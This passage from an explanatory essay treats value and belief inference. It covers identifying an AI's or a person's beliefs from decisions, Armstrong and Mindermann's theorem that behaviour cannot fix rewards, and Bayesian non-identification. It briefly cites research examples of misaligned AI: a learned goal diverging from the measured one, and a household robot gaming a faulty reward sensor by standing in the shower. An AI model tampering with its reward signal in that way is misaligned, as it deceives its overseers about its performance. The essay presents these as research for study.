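Bellot and colleagues repeat the treatment example with weaker assumptions. They estimate that the two minimums fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88 if the AI's beliefs about the original setting can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. If the AI overlooks small differences in utility, the observer can't rule anything out unless the preference gap exceeds some threshold. For example, an AI that ignores differences below 0.1 might choose either treatment in the case where the better one was sure to cure at least 72 per cent and the other at most 64.

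The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the one its designers measure. Suppose that at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the designers' test are also healthy by the AI's own standard. The guaranteed minimums are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, both minimums fall to −1 and his observations are useless.

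Extra causal knowledge helps the observer. If he and the AI know that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, then under each treatment, patients naturally at level 1 recover at the same rate as patients whom the drug puts there. The AI must therefore expect treatment 1 to cure all patients on the second drug and treatment 0 to cure half, so it will choose treatment 1. This knowledge can't come from the recorded outcomes, since the two models in the table fit them equally well.

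### Finding beliefs by changing the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) reached a much more positive result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that knows which intervention has taken place and responds well without further training. **Regret** is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent has zero regret under every intervention in a large family, an observer who knows its utility function can use its decisions alone to work out the causes of everything that affects that utility, and their probabilities. If its regret is small but not zero, the observer recovers an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may miss weak causal links.

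The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. In Levine's illustration, a hidden variable with two values determines which of two treatments works. An experimenter sets it to 1 with probability $\alpha$ and varies $\alpha$. Suppose treatment A can work only when the variable is 1, and B only when it is 0. If the agent switches from B to A at $\alpha = 0.25$, the two are equally good in its view at that point:

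$$0.25 \times P(\text{A works} \mid 1) = 0.75 \times P(\text{B works} \mid 0)$$

The agent must therefore think that A is three times as likely to work when the variable is 1 as B is when it is 0. One switching point gives one equation, and the experimenter can get more equations by mixing other interventions.

The same idea can separate the two models of the medical AI. Suppose a proportion $\alpha$ of patients take the second drug, and the AI knows $\alpha$ but not which patients take it or what anyone's blood pressure is. Without the drug, the preference gap for treatment 1 is 0.2. With the drug it is an unknown $g$, so the average is

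$$0.2(1-\alpha) + g\alpha$$

If the AI has the second model, it switches to treatment 0 when $\alpha$ reaches one third, and the observer can deduce that $g$ is −0.4. If it has the first model, it never switches. To measure $g$ in that case, the observer would need another condition in which the AI prefers treatment 0.

(The medical AI borrows the method but doesn't meet all the conditions of the theorem. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility of every decision in every state of the environment, whereas here he knows only that the AI wants patients to recover. They also assume that the decision doesn't change the environment that determines its utility, though they expect to be able to drop this condition. And they exclude some finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much outcomes vary but not their average, and so never changes the best decision.)

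This result is compatible with that of Bellot and colleagues because the two observers have different data. One has watched the AI only when blood pressure varied naturally, while the other has also seen what the AI does when somebody fixes blood pressure, which is what the first is trying to predict. In intermediate cases, where the AI is also grounded in settings in which experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables, Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits on its preference gap are at least as tight as before. A second environment similarly helped to identify the bus manager's reward.

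Inferring the causal model would still not settle every question about fairness and harm. The model gives the probability of recovery under each treatment, but it may not determine whether a patient cured by one treatment would also have recovered on the other. That question compares the same person in two incompatible situations, and several answers can fit the same recovery rates.

The method also depends on knowing the goal. An AI with the first model might object to combining treatment 1 with the second drug, and subtract 1 from its utility whenever it does so. Its preference gap with the drug would then be $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so it too would switch at one third. An observer who thought it cared only about recovery would attribute the wrong beliefs to it.

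*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) gives a similar result for sequences of decisions. If an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can work out its environment's transition probabilities from its policy. By Levine's account, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals that chain together $n$ smaller ones, so making the chains four times as long halves it. The result holds even for agents that usually fail. But an optimal agent that considers only immediate results needn't learn the transition probabilities. The short-sighted bus manager's decisions, for example, were consistent with any belief about how fast engines wear out.

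### From an optimal AI to a doctor

The negative results apply to people at least as strongly. Suppose a doctor with the same records might choose either treatment even if she were perfectly rational, cared only about recovery and had correct beliefs about her current patients. Allowing for mistakes or other motives only adds possible explanations of her behaviour, so it can't help an observer rule out either treatment.

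The positive results are harder to apply to people because their biases can move the switching point. Suppose the doctor has the second model but is attached to treatment 1, and gives it up only when treatment 0 is better by more than 0.1. She switches when half, rather than a third, of her patients take the second drug. An observer who assumes she has no bias will conclude that her preference gap with the drug is −0.2, when it is −0.4. He could try to measure the bias on decisions where he already knows her beliefs, but he would have to assume that it is equally strong with the second drug.

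A doctor who always chooses well given her beliefs may still have wrong beliefs. Richens and Everitt infer that an agent's beliefs are accurate from its low regret, a measure of how well its decisions turn out. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If she makes good decisions there, and in many other altered conditions, without first learning by trial and error, she must understand fairly well how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. An observer can check how well she does from records of her patients' outcomes. If her results are poor, he can learn little about her beliefs from the theorem, and he can't use it to tell whether she misunderstands the diseases or reasons badly from a correct understanding.

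## Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on values, planning and simplicity

An observer who can't work out a doctor's beliefs from her decisions has still assumed that she wants her patients to recover. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if he assumed nothing about how well she pursues what she wants, he could learn nothing about her desires, even if he knew everything she would ever do. They also argue, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that preferring simple explanations wouldn't help him.

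### Every desire fits every behaviour

The person in their model acts in a Markov decision process with the reward left out. A reward $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and a policy $\pi$ picks one action in each state. This is less restrictive than it looks, because a state can include the person's whole history. As with the commuter, a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ are compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

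The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The commuter who takes her umbrella from habit has a planner of this kind. The second half of the theorem, that any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward, is true by definition. Behaviour therefore excludes the planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't exclude any reward.

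In the bus garage, a change of supplier was enough to identify the manager's costs because the observer knew that he followed the softmax formula under both suppliers. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, so observing a second environment no longer helps. The person may plan well in one environment and badly in the other, and their policy already specifies what they do in both.

Bayes' rule runs into the same difficulty. To find out how strongly behaviour supports a reward, the observer has to average over planners:

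$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The left side has no value until he supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive how things ought to be from any description of how they are. In their comparison, the person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward is the "ought".

### A man who means to save

Suppose a man puts $200 of his wages into savings every payday. The next day he spends another $200 at the shops, though he had meant to save that too. These are his only two decisions each month, and neither affects the other. His policy is to save on payday and spend at the shops.

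Most people would say that he wants to save and gives in to temptation. We can write this reading as a reward of 1 for saving and 0 for spending on both days, with a planner that takes the better action on payday but spends in the shops regardless of the reward. The table compares this reward and planner with four other pairs that produce the same behaviour. The last column shows what he would gain, measured by the reward in each pair, if his bank blocked his spending in the shops and moved the second $200 into savings.

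| Reading | Payday reward for saving / spending | Shop reward for saving / spending | Planner | Where he goes wrong | Gain from the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the better action on payday, always spends in the shops | In the shops | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Saves on payday and spends in the shops, whatever the reward | Nowhere | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Nowhere | −1 |
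| Greedy, negated | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | On both days | 1 |
| Ordinary, negated | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the worse action on payday, always spends in the shops | On payday | −1 |

The indifferent, greedy and negated greedy readings are **degenerate decompositions**, which anyone could write down for any policy without thinking about the person. In the greedy reading, he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else. A far-sighted planner would reach the same policy, because no plan can beat collecting 1 at every step. This is why Armstrong, in an informal version of the argument, can replace the paper's greedy planner and its negative with a fully rational planner and a fully anti-rational one.

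The last row comes from a **sign flip**. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour as it was. The man now hates saving. On payday he does the opposite of what he wants, and in the shops, where the ordinary reading had him giving in to temptation, he happens to get it right.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) attributes some of the strange readings to allowing a person to behave arbitrarily differently in different environments. Requiring the same planner in every environment would eliminate some of these readings, but not the sign flip, because someone who always pursues a reward acts just like someone who always avoids the negative of that reward, whatever the environment.

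The same act can be sensible under opposite desires, so the ambiguity isn't limited to implausible cases like a man who hates money and saves it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only one unlikely combination could beat, and Bob has been playing as if he had that combination. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think the odds are against Bob having the winning hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has it. In this situation, one reward is exactly the negative of the other. Seeing how she reached her decision might show which she wants, if the observer knew what each part of the process represented.

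Even a machine's complete program may not be enough to determine what it values. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The machine may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may value pressing the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. The same program, only a few lines long, fits all three interpretations.

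### What ignorance of the reward can cost

Suppose the bank now takes over both of the man's monthly decisions. It doesn't know his reward but wants to limit the harm it could do. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so the bank's regret, measured by his reward, is at most 2 per decision, or 4 a month.

If the bank always saves, its regret is 0 when saving is worth 1 and spending −1, but 4 when those values are reversed. If it tosses a coin for each decision, it loses on average half the difference in value between the two actions. This average loss is never more than 2 a month, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

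To see why, let $R$ be the reward for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart in value, and call their values $M$ and $m$. The gap $M-m$ is the largest regret any policy could have. A policy with value $V$ under $R$ has regret $M-V$. Under $-R$ the best possible value is $-m$ and this policy gets $-V$, so its regret is $V-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is half of that or more. Since every reward fits the man's behaviour, the bank can't rule out either $R$ or $-R$.

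Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine that observes its rewards through a faulty sensor. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Either staying in the shower or baking cakes instead could be a mistake, because the shower reading may be false, or it may be right and the reading for cakes false. If the sensor can be faulty in any way, each true reward has an opposite that would produce the same readings when combined with a suitable fault. In the human case, the planner takes the place of the fault.

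*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for smaller collections of rewards, provided they are varied enough. In the simplest case, only one of two states has any value, and the agent doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever one has value.

Armstrong and Mindermann also call the potential regret near-maximal. This applies to a bolder bank that settles on one reward and maximises it. If the bank settles on $R$ and the true reward is $-R$, it picks the worst possible policy.

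An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to put more weight on simplicity. Another pointed out that existing methods perform well enough in practice despite the ambiguity. The bound is consistent with that, because it concerns the worst case and ignores how probable each reward is. A bank that was nearly certain the man wanted to save would expect to do him very little harm by saving for him. But it would need a reason for its certainty, and the theorem shows that it can't find one in his behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues say that their result isn't surprising, and take it as a reason to spell out how the observed reward relates to the true one.

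### Measuring simplicity

Results of this kind usually stop being a problem once simpler hypotheses are treated as more probable. A scientist who draws a straight line through ten points could have drawn infinitely many wiggly curves through them, but nobody thinks the choice is arbitrary, because the line is simpler. Perhaps the ordinary reading of the saver is likewise simpler than the alternatives.

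Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, written $K$. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A short program can print a million sevens, but the shortest program that prints a million random digits is usually one that contains the digits, which takes about 3.3 million bits. A prior based on this measure halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit.

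No program can calculate $K$ for every object. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. So although writing a short program for an explanation shows that it is simple, there is no general method for showing that an explanation is complex.

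### Why the degenerate readings are simple

A programmer can take the simplest pair $(p,R)$ compatible with the man's behaviour, whatever it is, and construct each of the degenerate pairs from it as follows.

1. Run $p$ on $R$. The result is his policy $\pi$. This takes one extra instruction, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair.
2. For the indifferent reading, write a planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$, and add a reward of 0 everywhere.
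3. For the greedy reading, write a reward that runs $\pi$ in the given state, returns 1 if $\pi$ picks the given action and returns 0 otherwise. Then add a planner that loops through the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward.
4. For its negated twin, put a minus sign in front of both parts.

None of these instructions depends on how complicated the man is. If $c$ is the most that any of the conversions adds to the length of a program, then

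$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; \min_{p(R)=\pi} K(p,R) + c$$

Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10 million bits and $c$ is 300. The ordinary reading, like every compatible pair, then takes at least 10 million bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 10,000,300. The ordinary reading can therefore be at most 300 bits shorter than a degenerate pair, but it may be longer by any amount.

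The sign flip adds two minus signs to the ordinary reading to get its negative. Adding two more restores the original, so the two readings differ in complexity by at most $c$. This holds even if the ordinary reading is the simplest of all.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results on the condition that the programming language can express the conversions briefly. Some such condition is unavoidable. Adding an interpreter of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another, so complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a language in which their conclusion is false, because the symbol "0" stands for the ordinary reading and every other pair takes an enormous program.

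Such a language has to be very peculiar, however. If we only add "0" to an ordinary language as an abbreviation for the ordinary reading, the degenerate pairs become short too, because a programmer can write "0", run that reading's planner on its reward to get the policy, and build the pairs from the policy. To keep them long, the language must also make it laborious to run a planner or write a minus sign. Anyone who designed it that way would be deliberately building in a preference for the ordinary reading.

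Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if $c$ is a number they "feel is intuitively low enough", but they don't specify a number. A NeurIPS reviewer of a draft with a different proof complained that the constant might be large and asked for an upper limit, because the number of possible programs doubles with every bit. If $c$ were only 20, there would be about a million times as many programs within $c$ bits of the minimum as at or below it, so being "among the simplest" would not mean much. The published proof is cleaner but still sets no limit on $c$. In practice, the conversions look like a few lines of code, which is a good reason to expect a small constant in the languages people use.

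### Charging for time, or for imbalance

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and the greedy reading is computationally wasteful. To choose among four actions, its planner computes four rewards, and each computation runs the whole policy again. An appendix to the paper therefore considers measures that add a penalty for running time.

One of these measures adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. Running the policy four times instead of once then adds only about two bits. The other measure adds the number of steps itself, so if the policy takes a million steps, the greedy reading adds about three million more than running the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting planners read the source code of the reward. A planner can then check whether the reward merely encodes a policy and, if so, run that policy once. The indifferent reading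 doesn't need this, since its planner runs the policy once anyway. They only sketch the proof. A critic who doesn't allow planners to read source code could still reject the greedy pairs as too slow, but not the indifferent pair.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the indifferent reading has the simplest possible reward and the greedy reading has a very simple planner. As Armstrong puts it, complexity can move from one part to the other without increasing the total.

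Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate readings. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the observer could then use the indifferent reading in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, choosing the split to meet this requirement. The observer might say, for example, that the saver saves on payday from blind habit and spends in the shops because he gets a reward for spending there. They admit that this may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but see no reason to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler.

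Machine-learning engineers usually encourage simplicity through **regularisation**, which penalises a model for features such as large weights. In his introduction to Armstrong's version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation in general, although he finds it suggestive.

### The conjecture about the ordinary reading

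The argument so far shows that the degenerate readings are near minimum complexity, but not that the ordinary reading is any further from it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much further. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, but they have no formal definition of this. They say that having one would probably solve the whole problem.

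The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, which *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* also states, makes it clearer what they need to show. Write $K(x \mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $y$ as an input. Because any compatible pair yields the policy,

$$K(p,R) \;\approx\; K(\pi) + K(p,R \mid \pi)$$

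where the error grows only with the logarithm of the complexity. For a degenerate pair the last term is a small constant. For the ordinary reading, it is the number of bits needed to pick out that reading for someone who already knows everything the man would ever do. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this number is large.

Their first argument appeals to the detail of human biases. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. To describe this anchoring effect properly, a planner must include its size and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. There are many other biases, and each differs from person to person.

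This shows that the ordinary reading is complex, but people's behaviour is complex too. A complete policy already includes what someone would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number. It doesn't include the verdict that paying more because of the number is a mistake, whereas paying more because the chocolate tastes better isn't. Only verdicts like this one add to $K(p,R \mid \pi)$. A reasonable pair supplies them for every possible situation, since anyone who has it can calculate how far each action falls short of the best. In the degenerate readings the shortfall is trivial: nothing the man does is a mistake, or everything is. (The paper gives the regret of the negated greedy pair as −1 at each step. By its own definition of regret the figure is 1.)

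If one short rule generated all the verdicts, describing them would take few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no such rule exists, because the verdicts vary so much. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break one of Savage's postulates. The people they asked disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's assessments of their own values can also depend on the order of the questions. A description of what the saver "really" wants would therefore also contain information about the culture and recent history of whoever wrote it.

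That is good evidence that verdicts about rationality don't simply follow from behaviour, but weaker evidence that they take many bits to specify. If there were a thousand schools of thought about rationality, each with a short rule, ten bits would be enough to identify someone's school. The conjecture is true only if the rules themselves are long and contain many separate judgements.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and lately computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to desires without finding one. The most explicit attempt, revealed preference, treats behaviour as rational, so it cannot distinguish a man who wants to save but fails from one who never wanted to. They call this record indicative, not a proof. The failure to find a simple method cannot prove that none exists, because short programs can be very hard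 to find.

The NeurIPS reviewer who worried about the constant also objected that the draft simply assumed the ordinary reading was more complex. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained the assumption.

### Could the ordinary reading be the simplest after all?

The shortest program for the saver's behaviour might use the ordinary reading. A realistic policy would cover thousands of shops, prices, moods and companions, and the shortest description of it might be a wish to save together with an account of when his resolve fails. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the ordinary one, because the shortest way to write down $\pi$ would be to write down the ordinary pair and run it. Armstrong and Mindermann's results do not rule this out.

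Physics offers a reason to take the possibility seriously. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens, or put the entire history into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. These alternatives are as easy to construct as the degenerate readings of the saver, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. It is useful because real laws compress the record enormously, and a list of events cannot do this unless it uses the laws to generate the events.

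The comparison with physics fails for the sign flip. Writing the laws of physics with two minus signs that cancel wouldn't matter, because both versions predict the same result for every experiment. With the saver, the bank already knows what he would do in every situation and wants to know whether to block his spending. His reward and its negative lead to opposite decisions, and if their complexities differ by only a few bits, a prior based on length hardly favours either. The shortest program for a human being might also have dozens of interacting parts, none of which is plainly a planner or a reward. Somebody would then have to decide which parts count as what the man wants and which as his failure to get it.

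A different response is to accept that simplicity isn't enough and add some common-sense assumptions. One commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. If we grant that he didn't want to stab himself, that one example is enough to reject the anti-rational reading. He thought that a handful of such constraints, checked against plenty of data, might leave mostly harmless rewards. Another commenter suggested requiring that the reward be simple, that the planner be quick to run and that the person be much better than chance at getting what they want. He then noticed that this would tend to mistake simple steps toward people's goals for the goals themselves. For example, we might conclude that the saver loves shopping trips.

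Armstrong agreed that a few assumptions would rule out all the pairs he had listed. A single bit of information is enough to exclude any particular reward. But he expected many of the remaining rewards to be simpler than the right one, and an observer who excluded them all would have specified the man's desires by hand. His estimate of how much information that would take depends on the conjecture. If the ordinary reading is only slightly more complex than the policy, a few well-chosen assumptions might be enough, but if it is far more complex, the assumptions would have to supply most of its content.

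## What Bayesian inference does with explanations that fit equally well

An observer with several explanations that fit equally well can still apply Bayes' rule to them. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that this situation, known as a lack of identification, "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in Koop, Pesaran and Smith, 2011, *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*). Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. But he says that some quantities will have a posterior identical to their prior, which means that the data don't change the observer's beliefs about them.

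The odds between two equivalent explanations, $A$ and $B$, are such a quantity. Dividing Bayes' rule for $A$ by Bayes' rule for $B$ makes their equal likelihoods cancel:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(D \mid B)\,P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Take the commuter again. Let $A$ be the explanation that she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the cost of a soaking at 10, and $B$ the explanation that she puts them at 0.6 and 5. Both imply that she carries her umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings. Under a third explanation, $C$, she carries it on half of them. The observer starts out almost sure of $C$:

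| Data | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Carries it on 46 of 63 mornings (favours $A$ and $B$ over $C$ by about 1,000 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Carries it on 73 of 100 mornings (about 59,000 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| Unlimited, at a rate of 73 per cent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The data all but eliminate $C$ and leave $A$ twice as probable as $B$, as it was at the start. The posterior therefore divides probability among equivalent explanations in the same proportions as the prior. If the prior had given $A$ 299 times the probability of $B$, the posterior would put 99.7 per cent on $A$. If the observer had left $B$ out, he would end up certain that she puts the chance of rain at 0.3. The extra certainty would come entirely from the omission, since his records would be the same as those of the observer in the table.

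### Learning about something that the data don't identify

The probability of $A$ rose from 0.02 to 0.65, although the data can't distinguish it from $B$. Someone who compared only these two figures might conclude that the data had identified the commuter's belief. Koop and colleagues warn economists about this mistake, because many of them compare priors with posteriors to see which quantities their data identify. The posterior of an unidentified quantity is guaranteed to equal its prior only if the prior treats it as independent of everything the data identify and every combination of values is possible.

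Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, gives a more general rule. Where possible, split the unknowns into a part $\phi$ that fixes the probability of all the data and a remainder $\psi$. Unlimited data reveal $\phi$. They say nothing more about $\psi$, so

$$P(\psi \mid \phi, D) = P(\psi \mid \phi)$$

and the posterior for $\psi$ ends up as whatever the prior said about $\psi$ given the true value of $\phi$. For the commuter, $\phi$ is the product $qc$, which the heavier umbrellas showed to be 3, and $\psi$ can be her belief $q$.

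Suppose an observer starts by treating all values of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and, independently, all values of $c$ from 0 to 20. Once he knows that $qc$ is 3, he can rule out any $q$ below 0.15, because $c$ would have to exceed 20. The density of the remaining values is proportional to $1/q$, so his median estimate of her belief $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.39. He has learned something about $q$ even though no amount of data will determine its value.

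His colleague has the same prior for $q$ but assumes that $c$ lies between 1 and 20 and thinks about it in proportions, so a cost between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. When she learns that $qc$ is 3, she considers all values of $q$ from 0.15 to 1 equally likely, and her median for $q$ rises to 0.575. Both priors look neutral, but the two observers will never agree about what the commuter believes, even though they agree about everything she does.

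Gustafson reports that the limiting posteriors in models he had studied were mostly narrower than one might expect, and he counts this in favour of the method. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, see this as a danger, because even a seemingly uninformative prior can give a posterior that is precise without justification. The umbrella example supports both views. The lower limit of 0.15 follows from the data and the assumption that $c$ is at most 20, but the difference between 0.39 and 0.575 comes only from which prior each observer chose as neutral about $c$.

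Evidence can change the odds between two broad theories even when both can accommodate whatever happens. Suppose that a theory of deliberation and a theory of habit start with even odds. The deliberation theory gives a chance of 1/2 to a carrying rate of 73 per cent and 1/2 to a rate of 50 per cent, while the habit theory gives them 1/10 and 9/10. If the rate turns out to be 73 per cent, the odds move to 5 to 1 in favour of deliberation. The prior already contained this ratio, because before anyone watched her it gave deliberation with a 73 per cent rate a probability of 0.25, and habit with the same rate 0.05. Giacomini and colleagues prove that if the theories allow the same distributions of data and have the same prior over them, their odds never move.

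### What ten bits are worth

Under a simplicity prior of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the odds of $A$ to $B$ depend only on the lengths of their shortest programs, $L_A$ and $L_B$:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2^{\,L_B - L_A}$$

If $A$ is 10 bits shorter, which is little more than one character of ordinary computer text, the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

Explanations of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very different probabilities. If two readings of the saver each take about 10 million bits and differ by 300, their lengths differ by only 0.003 per cent, but a simplicity prior favours the shorter one by about $10^{90}$ to 1. A proof that the degenerate readings are within a constant of the simplest one in complexity doesn't show that a simplicity prior assigns them equal probability, or even a noticeable one.

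It doesn't show which reading the prior favours, either. Suppose each minus sign adds 5 bits to a program, and the programming language has a built-in routine that finds the largest number in a list. The ordinary reading, in which the man wants to save, uses this routine and his reward unchanged. Its negative, in which he hates saving and picks whatever serves his aims worst, needs two minus signs. These add 10 bits, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that he wants to save. In a language whose routine finds the smallest number, and which stores its tables with the signs reversed, the same calculation gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that he hates saving. Neither convention is bizarre, since some programmers maximise rewards and others minimise losses.

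Such a head start matters little between hypotheses that predict different behaviour. The 63 mornings in the table shifted the odds by a factor of about 1,000, which would be enough to cancel a 10-bit head start for $C$. Between equivalent hypotheses, no amount of behavioural data reduces the head start.

Anyone who chooses a language because it gives odds of 1,024 to 1 against the man hating saving already has an opinion about what people want, and the prior only reflects that opinion. The choice may still be sensible, since arguably nobody seriously thinks he hates saving.

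### Predictions, and averages over goals

Once the observer has ruled out $C$, he expects the commuter to carry her umbrella on 73 per cent of ordinary mornings, whether he assigns $A$ a probability of 2/3 or 1/10.

The division matters when conditions change. Suppose that on some mornings she hears a forecast of 0.3 and believes it. Under $A$ she still carries the umbrella 73 per cent of the time, but under $B$ only 38 per cent. With odds of 2 to 1, the observer predicts 61 per cent, which is wrong under either explanation. If he gets to watch such mornings, he can quickly learn which explanation fits better. If she carried the umbrella on 15 of 20 of them, the odds of $A$ to $B$ would go from 2 to 1 to about 600 to 1.

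Averaging the latent variables across explanations can produce an explanation that fits the data worse than any of them. With odds of 2 to 1 between the two explanations, the commuter's average belief is 0.4 and her average cost is 8.33. Their product is 3.33 rather than 3, so someone with that belief and cost would carry an umbrella on 79 per cent of mornings.

Averages over goals can mislead in a more serious way. Suppose the bank gives equal probability to the saver's reward $R$ and to its negative. The expected reward of any action is then

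$$\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12(-R) = 0$$

so the bank is indifferent between all of them, and a fee of a penny would decide what it does with his money. If it gives $R$ a probability of 2/3 instead, the average is $R/3$, and if it gives $R$ 51 per cent, the average is $0.02R$. Both rank the man's options exactly as $R$ does. When the only candidates are a reward and its negative, a bank that averages them does what it would have done if it had been certain of the more probable one. Averaging gives it no protection if that one is wrong.

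The average also depends on the scale of each reward, which behaviour doesn't determine. Tripling the reward doesn't change the behaviour of a planner that always picks the largest or smallest number. But if the bank writes the negative reward as $-3R$ and keeps the odds at 2 to 1, the average becomes $\tfrac23 R - R = -\tfrac13 R$, which reverses the advice. Limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, prevents this, but it also assumes something about how much is at stake for the man under each reading.

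### Checking probabilities that nobody can score

Forecasters are **calibrated** if the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Anyone can check this for rain by keeping a record. If one observer gives 2/3 to $A$ and 1/3 to $B$ for each of a thousand similar commuters, and another gives 1/3 and 2/3, both make the same predictions about umbrellas and get the same score every morning. Unless someone learns what the commuters believed, nobody can tell which observer was calibrated. A machine that learned its posterior only by predicting umbrellas would have the same problem, because its training score wouldn't depend on how it divided the probability between $A$ and $B$.

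A theorem guarantees calibration even for unidentified quantities, but under a strong condition. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, explains that an interval with a 95 per cent posterior probability contains the truth in 95 per cent of cases if the true values are distributed across cases exactly as in the prior. For any one true value, unlimited data make the interval either certain to contain it or certain to miss it. The observer who treated all costs from 0 to 20 as equally likely ends up with a central 90 per cent interval of 0.165 to 0.91 for the commuter's belief. If she actually puts the chance of rain at 0.95, more data will make him more likely to report an interval that excludes that value.

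Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, simulated what happens when the condition fails. Their simulated surveys estimate how common a trait is among 500 people, typically with about a third not answering. The people who don't answer may differ from those who do, and the survey can't show by how much. They measured this difference in log-odds. On that scale, if half of those who answer have the trait, a difference of 2 means that 88 per cent of the others have it. They compared three kinds of interval, each meant to contain the truth 95 per cent of the time: one that assumes no difference, a Bayesian one that treats all differences from −2 to 2 as equally likely, and a cautious one designed to work for the least favourable difference in that range. The table gives the share of 10,000 simulated surveys in which each interval contained the truth.

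| True differences in the simulation | Assumes no difference | Bayesian | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −2 to 2 | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
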